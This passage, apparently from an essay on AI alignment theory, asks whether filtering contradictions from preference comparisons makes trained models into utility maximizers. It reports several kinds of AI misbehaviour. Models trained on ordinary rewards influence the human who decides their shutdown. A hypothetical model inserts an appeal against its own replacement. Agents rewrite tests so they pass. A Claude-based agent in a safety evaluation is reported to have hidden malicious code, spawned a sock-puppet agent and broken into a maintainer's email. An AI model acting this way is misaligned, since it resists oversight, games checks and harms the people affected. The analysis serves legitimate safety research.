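| Neural network, unseen grids | Length-discounted | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, unseen prompts | Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, unseen prompts | Length-discounted | 1.00 | 0.97 |

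The usefulness scores don't reflect the value a model loses by sometimes choosing the less valuable coin. On a prompt with a coin worth 2 in the short run and one worth 4 in the long run, a model that always presses the button collects 4 and one that presses it half the time collects 3 on average, but both get the maximum score.

These agents count as having no preference because Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses each. This definition is so permissive that the policy described earlier, which gave three responses probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent, would lack a preference among them, even though those probabilities came from a single reward score per response. A more informative test is whether the probabilities change when one option improves.

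The language model's results come close to such a test. Across the 1,000 test prompts, the coin in the long run was worth between 1 and 25 more than the coin in the short run. The model chose the long run 436 times and the short run 564 times. Its average neutrality of 0.97 means that its choice of length can have been fixed on at most 3 or 4 percent of prompts. A much larger coin in the long run therefore rarely settled the choice, even though the model always took the larger of two coins after pressing the button, when the length was the same. This is the pattern of a preferential gap, and one reader of Thornley's post had called it unnatural for an advanced AI.

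The gap depends on how the two lengths are rewarded. When Thornley and colleagues stopped equalizing the rewards and varied the value of one coin, neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. A neutrality of 0.5 corresponds to choosing one length about 89 percent of the time, so an agent can count as fairly neutral while strongly favoring one length.

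Cullen and colleagues also gave the language model 100 prompts in which it could influence the human who decides when to shut it down. In their example, leaving the human alone gives a 90 percent chance of early shutdown with 21 coins and a 10 percent chance of late shutdown with 46, an average of 23.5 coins. Influencing the human gives a 25 percent chance of early shutdown with 8 coins and a 75 percent chance of late shutdown with 30, an average of 24.5. A maximizer of expected coins would influence the human. The model trained on ordinary rewards did so 91 percent of the time, and the model trained to have gaps in its preferences 47 percent.

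This is weaker support than it looks. Leaving the human alone yields more coins for either shutdown time, so Thornley's theory predicts that an agent with the right preference gaps would always leave the human alone. A rate of 47 percent is what we would expect from a model that had only learned to choose at random between two plausible answers.

An agent with these gaps can still act much like an expected utility maximizer. Thornley has proved that, under some further conditions, it acts roughly like one that is certain it can't affect when it gets shut down.

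The more important result here is Thornley and colleagues' proof that any policy that maximizes expected total reward over a series of runs must be fully neutral and fully useful. The reward is a single number, so it has no cycles, and the training objective has the form of expected utility. Yet the best policy chooses between individual runs as if it couldn't compare them. A coherent reward therefore doesn't guarantee that the trained model's preferences will be complete.

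### Where a filtered ranking gets its completeness

A judge comparing two responses can usually pick a winner or declare a tie. A tie may mean that the responses are equally good, that the judge can't tell which is better, or that each is better in a way the judge can't weigh against the other. All three look the same in the data, and coherence filtering doesn't turn any of them into a preference for one response over the other.

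With three responses and ties allowed, there are 27 possible patterns of verdicts. Two are cycles, which the filter removes. Of the other 25, only 13 fit a ranking in which ties mean indifference. The remaining 12 are of two kinds, with six patterns of each, depending on which response gets which letter. In one kind, the judge prefers A to B and B to C but calls A and C tied. In the other, it prefers A to B but calls both tied with C. The small-improvement test is meant to detect this second kind, with A as the improved version of B. So the filter can leave verdicts that contain no cycle but fit no complete ranking, which is the possibility that Thornley says Omohundro missed.

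The reward then supplies the missing comparisons. If A beats B and both tie with C, wins minus losses gives A a score of 1, C a score of 0 and B a score of −1. Training pushes the policy to favor A over C and C over B, although the judge had no preference in either pair. If all three tie, they get equal scores, as if they were equally good. A single number can't represent two responses as incomparable, so the reward's format makes the ranking complete whether or not the judge's preferences are. The trade-offs between prompts also come from the reward's format, since the judge never compares responses to different prompts.

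A developer could check whether a judge's ties are gaps in its preferences by correcting a small mistake in one of two tied responses. If the judge prefers the corrected version to the original but still calls it tied with the other response, the tie wasn't simple indifference. The tie might still reflect a limit on what the judge can notice, since a small difference is easier to see between two nearly identical texts. Larger corrections would help separate these explanations.

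Telling the judge to always pick a winner would remove the ties from the data, but it could also create cycles. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, can't compare either with C, and flips a coin whenever it has to choose. A quarter of the time, it will pick both B over C and C over A, which completes a cycle. The filter would then delete one of the three verdicts as a mistake, possibly the preference for A over B, which was the only one that wasn't a coin flip. Such coin flips may partly explain why the decisive prompt in the experiments by Liu, Zhang and colleagues produced more cycles than the cautious one.

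## What it takes for behaviour to count as utility maximization

Wentworth and Petersen could agree on what an agent would do and still disagree about whether it was a maximizer. People who say that a model maximizes utility may be making any of three claims:

- Some utility function fits its choices.
- A simple utility function over states of the world fits its choices, for example one that counts the lives a hospital saves.
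- The model contains a representation of a goal and consults it when it plans.

A robot that only twitches can be described as maximizing some utility function, but not a simple one over states of the world, because the twitching doesn't steer the world toward any particular state.

A simple function over states can also fit the behaviour of something that has no goal inside it. In *Agency and Coherence*, replicators start with random reflexes, each of which turns one situation into another. Some replicators end up back in the situation they started from. Suppose only those that keep reaching food survive to copy themselves. After many generations, we could predict the survivors' behaviour from a utility function that gives 1 to states with food and 0 to all others. But a survivor still has only reflexes, with no representation of food and no way to compare routes to it. If we moved it to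 a place where one of its reflexes led away from food, it would still follow that reflex, whereas an agent that planned could take another route.

| Agent | Some utility function fits | A simple one over states fits | Consults a goal when planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitching robot | Yes | No | No |
| Replicator with selected reflexes | Yes | Yes, in its usual surroundings | No |
| Chess program that searches ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes |

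Expected utility theory allows both kinds of utility in this table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that we can start from preferences and derive utilities that represent them, or start from utilities and use them to determine what to prefer. An observer derives the replicator's utilities from its behaviour. The chess program starts with a way of scoring positions and uses the scores to choose its moves.

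### A utility function for a robot that twitches

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, shows that every policy maximizes some utility function. The function depends on the whole history of the world up to each action:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

A robot might twitch left, right and right again, whatever happens around it. If each twitch earns a reward of 1, the most available at any step, no other policy can do better than the robot's.

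| Movements | Total utility |
|---|---|
| Left, right, right | 3 |
| Left, right, left | 2 |
| Left, left, left | 1 |
| Right, left, left | 0 |

The sum needs to change if the robot's actions can affect how long it runs. A robot that spent its first step plugging itself in might later collect more points than one that twitched until its battery died. We can fix this by giving no more points once the robot departs from the policy, so the robot that plugs itself in on its first step gets 0.

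This utility function gives the robot no reason to protect its power supply. A function that counted twitches would give it one, because a robot with more power can twitch for longer. That function might also give the robot a reason to stop people from unplugging it. Both functions can fit the behaviour of a robot that we have only seen twitching.

Shah's function can't be used to predict behaviour, because we have to know what the policy does before we can write the function down. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms don't solve this problem. If every action has a guaranteed result, the axioms about lotteries don't apply, and the only remaining requirement is that preferences over histories be transitive. Any observed behaviour is consistent with that requirement, because we see an agent end up with only one history, and we can rank it first and the others below it without creating a cycle.

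The construction also covers language models. They choose their words partly at random, but we can count the random numbers as part of the history. Some utility function therefore fits a model before any training, after training on cyclic comparisons, and after training on filtered ones. So coherence filtering can't make a model more of a maximizer in this sense.

Shah concludes that the familiar worries about expected utility maximizers are really about agents that pursue goals or explicitly maximize a reward, and that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee either. He sets aside the separate argument that people are likely to build goal-directed agents whether or not any theorem requires it.

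### Restricting what the utility depends on

The claim that an agent maximizes utility rules out some behaviour once we limit what the utility can depend on. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky gives the example of Alice, who has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, and then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 fewer apples than she started with.

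Alice paid 4 apples for each orange and sold two oranges, one for 2 apples and the other for 3, so no fixed exchange rate between the fruits explains her trades. If she only cares about how much fruit she ends up with, she has wasted some. Using Shah's construction, we could still say that she wanted to make exactly these trades in this order. Yudkowsky excludes that by assuming that Alice wants more of each fruit.

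Even with this restriction, more than one utility function may fit the behaviour. Suppose Yudkowsky's hospital administrator accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life saved, rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and has no options in between. A price of $510,000 per life then fits the spending as well as a price of $590,000.

### Whether real agents fit the restriction

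In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Richard Ngo (2019) doubts that any such restriction works for agents that act over time. He compares two ways of defining outcomes, using the example of a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco.

No series of choices could count as incoherent if outcomes are whole histories of the universe. The traveller, for example, may like going round in circles. If outcomes are instead states of the world at a single moment, the round trip is a waste, provided the traveller could have stayed put. A coherent agent then has a fixed value for each state and always takes the action with the highest expected total value, counting both the next state and whatever it can reach from there.

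Ngo points out that no coherence theorem requires utilities to be about momentary states, and some sensible goals aren't. Suppose an author wants to write a book that somebody will read every year for a thousand years. No snapshot of the world could show whether the author has succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may have been lost or faked. Shah suggested to him the similar case of a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. The musician can still plan for this goal, so an agent can use a goal to plan even when no utility function over momentary states fits its choices.

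Ngo's other objection is that nobody ever returns to quite the same state. The traveller comes back to San Francisco a little older and with memories of the trip, so strictly speaking the traveller never chose between the same states twice and did nothing incoherent. We usually ignore such differences. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call that inconsistent, although accepting the second offer also leaves them with a memory of refusing the first. But we are the ones judging which details matter, and an agent could coherently care a great deal about details we ignore.

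Ngo would rather drop formal coherence as a way of predicting behaviour and talk about goal-directedness, which is admittedly a matter of judgment. He later added a note saying that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the broad argument. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* argues, with low confidence, that a single fixed utility function over states predicts the behaviour of humans and animals poorly, and that they are better described as having values whose influence on their decisions depends on context.

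These objections show that incoherence cannot be derived from behaviour alone, but a more modest test is still possible. An observer can decide beforehand which features of a state count, such as the traveller's location and money, and then check whether a utility function over those features predicts new choices. Because the predictions could fail, the claim that the agent maximizes utility is not trivial, but it applies only to that agent and those features. Anyone who measures a language model's preferences also decides which features count when they treat two differently worded questions as the same choice.

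### A pressure instead of a proof

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behaviour could be coherent but thinks people conclude too much from this. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* takes the same position, granting that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directedness. Coherence could still make goal-directed behaviour more likely without ruling out any behaviour.

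Her main argument is that coherence depends on what is inside an agent as well as on what it does. Two couples might each be sitting in a parked car, one because they are happy there and the other because they can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. They look the same from the outside, but we expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off.

Grace's more realistic example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week, a dollar more than at the start, and can't go in the morning. Some utility function fits these choices. But suppose the assistant wants the user to have a good membership and to save money, and weighs these aims differently in each comparison. Then it is wasting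 money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

The pressure could act in several ways. An agent might notice the problem and correct itself, its developers or a selection process might correct it, or more coherent agents might outcompete it. Grace works out only self-correction and expects the other cases to be similar.

She also argues that becoming more consistent will probably make an agent more goal-directed. For example, an agent that is indifferent about buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on a price of exactly twelve than to develop a desire for one particular sequence of purchases. A more consistent agent will also waste less, and so make more progress towards whatever it already favours. A company that keeps rotating between three chief executives with different plans achieves less than it would with any one of them.

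Grace leaves the strength of this pressure open. Humans still violate independence in the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years, so the pressure may be weak. Some odd preferences also put an agent under no internal pressure to change. For example, an agent can coherently value a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days. Its owner might still want to change it to suit the owner's own preferences.

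The weakest part of the argument is the idea of a preference inside an agent. Grace admits that it isn't clear which internal mechanisms should count, and suggests those that tend to favour some outcomes over others in a range of circumstances. This assumes a focus on outcomes, which is what Shah wanted an argument for. Her reply works best for an agent that already cares somewhat about what happens in the world. It explains how a weak goal could become stronger, but not where the weak goal comes from.

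### Good answers and good results

For a language model, an obvious place to look for that goal is in what the judge ranked. When a judge compares three emails to a professor, it ranks acts, since each email is something the model could write. Whether the professor grants an extension has no effect on the reward, because the developer calculates the reward before anyone sends an email.

The judge may well consider consequences. For example, it should rank sound medical advice above dangerous advice because of what would happen to a patient who followed it. But the reward depends on the judge's prediction, so it stays the same even if the patient later gets worse.

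A model that always writes the top-ranked response maximizes a utility function over its own outputs, where the utility of a response to a prompt is its place in the judge's ranking. This function is more informative than the one Shah built for the robot, because someone who knows the judge can use it to predict responses to new prompts. But it still assigns utility only to what the model writes, so a model can maximize it without having preferences about the effects of its answers.

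Suppose an operator plans to replace the model tomorrow with another that writes worse emails. A model that values writing good answers has no reason to do anything about this, and writes today's email as well as it can. A model that wants the world to contain as many good answers as possible has a reason to slip an appeal against the replacement into today's email, even if that makes the email slightly worse. People differ in the same way, since some refuse to lie while others would tell one lie to prevent two other lies.

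A written answer is also part of the world, so we could define a utility function over states that gives 1 to any state in which the conversation log contains a top-ranked answer. But an agent that maximized this function would do equally well by editing the log or getting another model to write the answer. An agent that only values its own writing would gain nothing from either.

On most prompts, these agents would behave identically and earn the same reward, because the only way they can get a good answer into the log is to write one. So we can't tell from the ranking alone which of them training will produce.

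### When the score depends on results

The difference between valuing outputs and valuing outcomes shrinks when developers score a long task by its result. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, lets it run commands for several hours, and then runs a set of tests. The reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. This reward depends only on the final state of the files, so every sequence of commands that leads to the same state earns the same reward.

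In a coding task, no fixed sequence of commands will work every time. An installation may fail or a file may be missing, so an agent that does well has to respond to what its last command did. "It will do whatever makes the tests pass" is then a shorter and better prediction than any description of the commands. The highest-scoring acts in such tasks are the ones with the best results, so an agent that values high-scoring acts will mostly behave like one that values the results.

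The length of a task matters because longer tasks have more routes to the same result and more obstacles to get around, but what the developer scores matters more. Training can reward results even when the agent writes only a single message, if the reward depends on whether the reader buys something afterwards. It can also reward acts in a task that takes hours, if a judge reads the transcript and grades how the agent worked.

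The state that earns the reward may differ from the one the developer wanted. All the tests pass if the agent fixes the code properly, but they may also pass if it rewrites the tests instead. A utility function over test results assigns the same utility to both outcomes.

That function also covers only a small part of the world for a short time. An agent that values only passing tests at the end of this task has a reason to avoid being switched off before it finishes, but none once the developer has scored the task. For an agent to resist shutdown in general, training would have to give it a goal that extends beyond the task.

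Good results don't show that a model consults a goal, either. Training on many tasks could have given it a habitual response to every common obstacle, much like the replicators' reflexes. A researcher could test this by telling the model that one of its usual steps no longer helps. If it drops the step at once, without further training, it is probably choosing its steps for their effects.

A pass-or-fail score can't contain a preference cycle, so training on test results needs no filter for contradictions. Developers need the filter when a judge compares attempts in pairs, and they mostly use such comparisons for writing and other work that is hard to check automatically. So the training that most directly rewards a model for changing the world often has no contradictions to remove.

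## What a coherent reward selects for in the model being trained

Developers score what a model writes or does, so its preferences matter in training only if they affect the score. The selection claim is that, of two otherwise identical models, the one with more coherent preferences over outcomes earns more reward from filtered comparisons. If so, training should tend to produce coherent models, because it adjusts a model's weights in whatever direction raises the reward. Whether the claim holds depends on whether the model judges pairs, writes single responses or works on long tasks.

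### A model that learns to judge

The claim is most likely to hold when the model being trained is itself a judge, as in *ELSPR*. Suppose the filtered data rank A over B, B over C, and A over C. A judge can match all three labels only if its verdicts on those pairs don't form a cycle.

The reward doesn't favor coherence by itself, though. The six possible rankings of three responses match 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 of the labels, and the two possible cycles match 2 and 1, so coherent and cyclic judges both average 1.5. A judge that ranks the responses backwards is coherent but matches none of the labels. Training pushes the judge toward the ranking in the data, and the judge becomes coherent because that ranking is coherent.

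If the filter had left in a label preferring C to A, the highest-scoring judge would have reproduced the cycle. The filter matters less if cycles come from random mistakes, because a judge can't learn to predict those on new responses. Training rewards consistency only in verdicts about responses, not in choices between outcomes in the world.

### A model that writes single responses

In the training loop that Liu and colleagues describe, the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the judge compares them only with others in the same group. Suppose the judge ranks a group of four emails to a professor without a cycle. Their scores are 3, 1, −1 and −3, which become advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Assume that the policy can write only these four emails, each with a probability of 25 percent, and that one update multiplies each probability by exp(0.2 × advantage) before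 rescaling. The new probabilities are about 32, 27, 22 and 19 percent.

The training program adds up the adjustments from every prompt in the batch and changes the weights. No term in that sum compares the model's choice on one prompt with its choice on another, and nobody offers the model a trade. A model might prefer a library to a museum, a museum to a park, and a park to a library when asked where a city should spend its money. It still gets the same reward as a model without that cycle if both write the same emails.

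Training on prompts that ask for a choice doesn't solve this, because the filter only removes cycles among responses to one prompt, and a cycle in the model's own choices can run across several. Suppose one user asks whether to take job A or job B, another asks about B and C, and a third asks about C and A. For the first user, the judge ranks every answer that recommends A above every answer that doesn't. It does the same with B for the second user and C for the third. There is no cycle within any one prompt for the filter to delete, so training teaches the model to recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A.

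For single responses, then, the selection claim is false as stated. Any pressure toward coherence has to come from how the model generalizes.

### An agent that can waste resources

On a long task, an agent can lose reward by being inconsistent. Suppose a developer gives an agent $1,000 to equip an office and scores it on the equipment and money it has at the end. If the agent swaps three printers in a circle at $20 a swap, it ends up with the first printer and $60 less, like the academic trading contracts with the dean. The swaps lower its score, so training makes them less likely. Unlike in Grace's argument about self-correction, the agent doesn't have to notice the waste for this to happen.

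How strong the pressure is depends on the cost of the mistake. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, measures an agent's regret as the share of the achievable success rate that it misses. For a choice between two actions,

regret = chance of picking the worse action × (better success rate − worse success rate) / better success rate.

If two actions succeed 80 and 40 percent of the time, an agent that picks the worse one a tenth of the time has a regret of 5 percent. If they succeed 80 and 79 percent of the time, picking the worse one equally often gives a regret of only about 0.1 percent. A regret below 1 percent therefore means that the agent picks the worse action less than 2 percent of the time in the first case, but it could pick the worse action almost 80 percent of the time in the second.

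So training can remove cycles that lose a lot of reward and leave those that lose little. A cycle loses no reward if it wastes only things that aren't scored. If the developer doesn't count the office staff's time, for example, the agent can make them unpack the same printer three times without losing any reward. If a judge ranks whole attempts instead, the pressure against cycles depends on the judge noticing the missing $60.

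### A lookup table and a planner

Even when consistent behaviour earns a higher reward, the reward depends only on the behaviour. Suppose two models give directions around a town. One stores an answer for every pair of places, while the other stores a map and searches it for the quickest open route.

| Request | Lookup table's answer | Planner's answer | Reward for table | Reward for planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
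| Station to hospital | Bridge | Bridge | 1 | 1 |
| Station to school | Tunnel | Tunnel | 1 | 1 |
| School to hospital | Ring road | Ring road | 1 | 1 |
| Station to hospital, bridge closed | Bridge | Tunnel, then ring road | 0 | 1 |

If training includes only the first three requests, the two models always get the same reward, even though only the planner uses a goal. Adding road closures to the training gives the planner an advantage, unless the table also has an entry for each closure.

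The table's weakness is its size. A table for four places needs 12 entries, one for each pair of start and destination, and a table for 1,000 places needs 999,000. A map of 1,000 places with four roads meeting at each has only 2,000 roads. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* argues more generally that, with enough entries, a program that stores the table is longer than one that computes the answers, even if an efficient code compresses the entries.

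### Why there may be pressure all the same

The best argument that training on single responses might still favour coherence is that a language model can't store a separate rule for every prompt. Choosing between any two of 24 options takes 276 rules, one for each pair, but only 24 scores, one for each option. Unlike rules for each pair, scores also let the model choose between two options it has never seen compared.

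Brown and Young (2026) tested something close to this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using small neural-network agents that navigate mazes. Each training maze contained one goal object, such as a red cross. An agent earned 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 for every other step. Of the 108 agents in the main analysis, 96 went through a second round of training, sometimes with the same goal object. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects.

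Training had never rewarded these agents for choosing between two objects, so they could have chosen erratically. Brown and Young used the Bradley-Terry formula to give each object a single score, fitting the scores to three quarters of the pairs. The scores predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs, compared with about half for guessing.

These agents acquired a fairly consistent ranking without any comparisons or filter. That supports the argument from generalization, but also suggests that coherence filtering isn't needed. The result may depend heavily on how simple the objects were, though. A network that favours crosses, and red a little less, will rank coloured shapes consistently, whereas jobs and medical treatments have no such obvious features. Brown and Young also tested only a ranking, not choices between lotteries, so the experiment provides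 no evidence about independence or continuity.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives two broader reasons to expect agents that look like maximizers. Competition may favour agents that an observer can describe as maximizing something, even if nobody designed them that way, and reinforcement learning trains agents on an explicit objective, the reward. The survey also notes, as a serious drawback of this picture, that exact maximization of expected utility would take unlimited computing power. A model of limited size has to use shortcuts, which can introduce inconsistencies as well as remove them.

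Even if training does push the model toward one compact standard, the standard that best fits a judge's comparisons is an estimate of what the judge will like. That estimate needn't include any preferences about the effects of the responses.

### Whether the model comes to pursue the score

A trained model may or may not adopt the objective it was trained on. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not the optimization target of models trained with policy-gradient methods, the family that includes group relative policy optimization. The reward is a number the training algorithm uses to strengthen whatever processing led to the response, not a prize the model receives. If a developer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the update strengthens its habits of spotting rubbish and carrying it to the bin. The update can't strengthen a plan to seize the button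 that triggers the reward unless the robot already acts on such a plan.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce models that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object in the room, selecting agents that earn reward also selects agents that go to red objects. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people mostly care about other things, such as food and friends.

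The maze experiments fit his view. The reward required both the right shape and the right colour, but when agents had to choose between the two, they generally favoured shape. Agents also kept valuing features of their first goal after a second round of training that no longer rewarded those features. When the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agents valued the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. An agent's preferences therefore depended on its whole training history and could not be inferred from the latest reward alone.

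Others think Turner's argument covers too few systems. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle when this is true. Some systems, such as chess programs that search ahead, clearly choose actions for their predicted score. A language model that only learned habits from its updates does not, but before answering, a capable model may reason about what will score well.

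Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind reinforcement learning from human feedback, restated the opposing worry at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He and Geoffrey Hinton argued there that training rewards models for getting high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano also said that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

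Christiano's example comes from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Field, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. When the project's maintainers obstructed it, the agent hid what it had done and created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code. It also broke into a maintainer's email.

Turner would not count this as pursuing reward. He distinguishes a model that pursues a higher reward number from one that finds an unintended way to meet the stated goal, and he thinks nearly all observed cases are the second kind. He proposes testing whether a model reliably chooses reward without a finished task over a finished task without reward. He has become less confident since 2022, partly because language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, which gives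 the updates some thoughts about reward to strengthen.

Whether the Claude agent was pursuing a high score or a completed challenge matters less for utility maximization, because both are outcomes. The agent found new ways to reach its outcome when the old ones failed, which fixed habits would not explain well. This is evidence that a trained model can pursue a result flexibly, but not that it makes the consistent trade-offs between results that the expected-utility axioms also require.

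If models learn to aim at the score itself, that would be the most direct way for a coherent reward to produce a maximizer, because the score is already a single number. But a model can aim at a high score whether or not the contradictions were removed from the comparisons behind it.

### What a selection theorem would have to assume

In *Selection Theorems* (2021), John Wentworth (johnswentworth) proposed a research programme that would replace arguments like these with proofs. A selection theorem shows what kind of agent a process such as natural selection, machine learning or competition for profit will favour across a broad class of environments. The theorem might establish what form the agent's goals take, what they are about, or how they correspond to parts of the physical system.

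Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* treats the coherence theorems as an early example of selection theorems. If every strategy that doesn't maximize expected utility is worse than some other strategy, we would expect selection to favour the better one, all else equal. Wentworth thinks the coherence theorems have the wrong form for real agents, because they take the available bets as given and assign utilities only to the outcomes of those bets. In a long review of the post, the commenter DragonGod adds that the theorems assume preferences that are complete, never change, and don't depend on how the agent reached its present situation.

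A theorem that led from filtered comparisons to expected-utility maximizers would need several assumptions about training:

- The tasks include choices in which incoherent preferences lose something, and the score counts the loss.
- These choices cover the outcomes we care about. An agent that learned to trade printers consistently might still have incoherent preferences about being switched off.
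- Training gets close to the highest possible reward. Otherwise even expensive cycles can survive.
- Separate rules for separate tasks would do worse than one standard, because the model has too little room for them or the tasks vary too much.

Training on single responses fails the first of these, and filtering the comparisons doesn't change that.

Wentworth expects progress on the last assumption to come from studying which solutions training can find. In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), he looks for solutions that are broad, meaning that small changes to the weights don't ruin them, and robust, meaning that small changes to the environment don't either. Gradual training is unlikely to find a high-scoring solution if everything near it scores badly. A varied environment also favours models that search for an answer when they need it, since training can't settle a choice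 in advance if it depends on information available only later. The planner's detour around the closed bridge is an example. Wentworth presents these as informal arguments that still need proofs.

Nayebi has proved theorems of this kind about an agent's knowledge of the world, using bets on how often an action will have a certain result. Suppose a lever opens a door 70 percent of the time, and the agent has to bet on whether ten pulls will open it more than k times or at most k times. The agent does best to bet on "more than k" for every k up to 6 and on "at most k" from 7 upwards. An observer who sees the agent switch between 6 and 7 can estimate that the lever works 65 percent of the time, and bets on more pulls give a more accurate estimate. An agent with low average regret on many such bets must therefore contain, at least implicitly, an approximate model of what its actions do.

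The theorems don't assume that the agent is perfect, but they cover only what the bets test. When the bets are on a single attempt, an agent can do well without an accurate model of the world. A policy that writes one response and never deals with the consequences is in a similar position. Nayebi's agents also receive their goals from whoever sets the bets. The theorems therefore show that competent agents need to understand the world, but not that they have coherent goals of their own.

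Nobody has yet proved that agent-like behaviour requires agent-like structure inside. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* calls the question heavily under-specified and reports that a research project on it was too short to find and prove a theorem. The standard difficulty is that a lookup table with enough entries could produce the same behaviour without that structure. A proof would have to assume something about the model's size or how training finds solutions, because the rewards alone can't rule out such a table.

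### What the filter adds

Much of the pressure toward utility maximization in these arguments would exist even if the contradictions were left in the preferences, because every common reward gives each response a single number. Liu and colleagues compared several such rewards for training Qwen3-14B.

| Source of the reward | Arena-Hard win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| The judge grades each response separately | 48.4 |
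| The judge ranks the whole group at once | 49.4 |
| Share of pairwise wins, no filter | 51.6 |
| Elo ratings from pairwise comparisons, no filter | 52.0 |
| Pairwise comparisons, filtered | 52.9 |

Elo ratings rise with each win and fall with each loss. Switching the reward from separate grades to unfiltered wins raised the win rate by 3.2 points, and adding the filter raised it by another 1.3. These figures measure the quality of the responses, so we can't tell from them whether any of the rewards made the model's preferences more coherent.

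The filter also has few opportunities to do so, because it leaves most groups unchanged. When it deletes a verdict, two scores change by one point each. Scores in a group of eight responses can range from −7 to 7, so most of the ranking stays the same.

Cleaner scores might still help a policy learn the judge's standard a little faster, which would slightly strengthen whatever pressure toward a single standard the reward already exerts. The filter matters more in training a judge, because there it changes the labels the judge learns to match.

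How closely the reward resembles a utility function depends more on other choices developers make than on filtering. A reward model that stays fixed during training gives a response the same score whatever else the policy writes, while a score based on filtered wins minus losses depends on the policy's other responses. Switching from filtered comparisons to a fixed reward model would therefore bring the reward closer to a utility function, even if the reward model's training data were full of cycles.

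## Experiments that trained models on filtered comparisons

Two studies have trained judges on comparisons with the contradictions removed. One deleted the comparisons that caused cycles, and the other replaced them with comparisons that fit a ranking.

### Deleting the cycles from a judge's lessons

*ELSPR* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to imitate the verdicts of a larger language model, the teacher. The researchers trained one judge on all the teacher's verdicts, one on the roughly 80 percent left after removing those that caused cycles, and one on a random 80 percent. They then tested the three judges on responses to AlpacaEval's instructions.

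Average non-transitivity was 64.28 percent for the judge trained on all the verdicts and 50.50 percent for the one trained on the filtered verdicts. The judge trained on a randomly cut dataset did about as well as the one trained on all the verdicts, so the smaller dataset doesn't explain the improvement. The filtered judge was also more transitive than its teacher.

These percentages look alarming because a single wrong verdict can raise them sharply. *ELSPR* identifies strongly connected components, which are groups of responses where each one beats every other, either directly or through a chain of wins. A consistent ranking has no such groups. Suppose a judge ranks eight responses perfectly except that it prefers the last to the first. A chain of wins then leads from any response to any other, so all eight form one component, although 27 of the 28 verdicts are right. A score of 50 percent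 therefore doesn't mean that half the verdicts are wrong, and it isn't comparable to the share of cyclic triples that Xu and colleagues measured.

The judge became much more consistent but hardly more accurate. Its agreement with humans rose by only 0.6 points.

Human annotators agreed with each other on 34.4 percent of the discarded pairs and 52.6 percent of the kept ones. Many of the discarded pairs therefore seem to have had no clear winner, because people would have agreed on the answers if the cycles had come mostly from the model's careless mistakes on easy questions. Either the two responses were about equally good, or people weighed accuracy, clarity and brevity differently. Deleting a pair does little harm in the first case but hides a real disagreement in the second.

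The filter may therefore have helped by removing doubtful labels, whether or not they were in cycles. A further control could test this by deleting the same number of pairs that people disagree about but that are not in any cycle. If that helped as much, searching for cycles would just be an easy way to find doubtful labels.

### Replacing contradictory comparisons

In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called REPAIR and tested it on human comparisons of summaries. The comparisons had few contradictions to begin with, and 98.4 percent of random groups of five summaries contained no cycle, partly because annotators had compared only about six pairs per text. The researchers therefore reversed a random tenth of the labels, which lowered the figure to 87.6 percent.

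REPAIR gives each summary a score equal to its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of comparisons it took part in. It ranks the summaries by score and writes out the comparisons that the ranking implies, which increased the number of comparisons from 14,800 to 30,900. A further version adds the opposite question, which summary is worse, and has 61,800 comparisons.

They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each version and measured three kinds of consistency. Transitivity is the share of groups of five summaries whose comparisons contain no cycle, which would be about 12 percent if the model chose at random. Order-independence is the share of pairs where the model's choice stays the same when the two summaries swap places in the prompt. Consistency under negation is the share of pairs where the model gives opposite answers to "which is better?" and "which is worse?"

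| Training data | Agreement with humans (%) | Transitivity (%) | Order-independence (%) | Consistency under negation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 81.1 | 70.2 | 63.8 |
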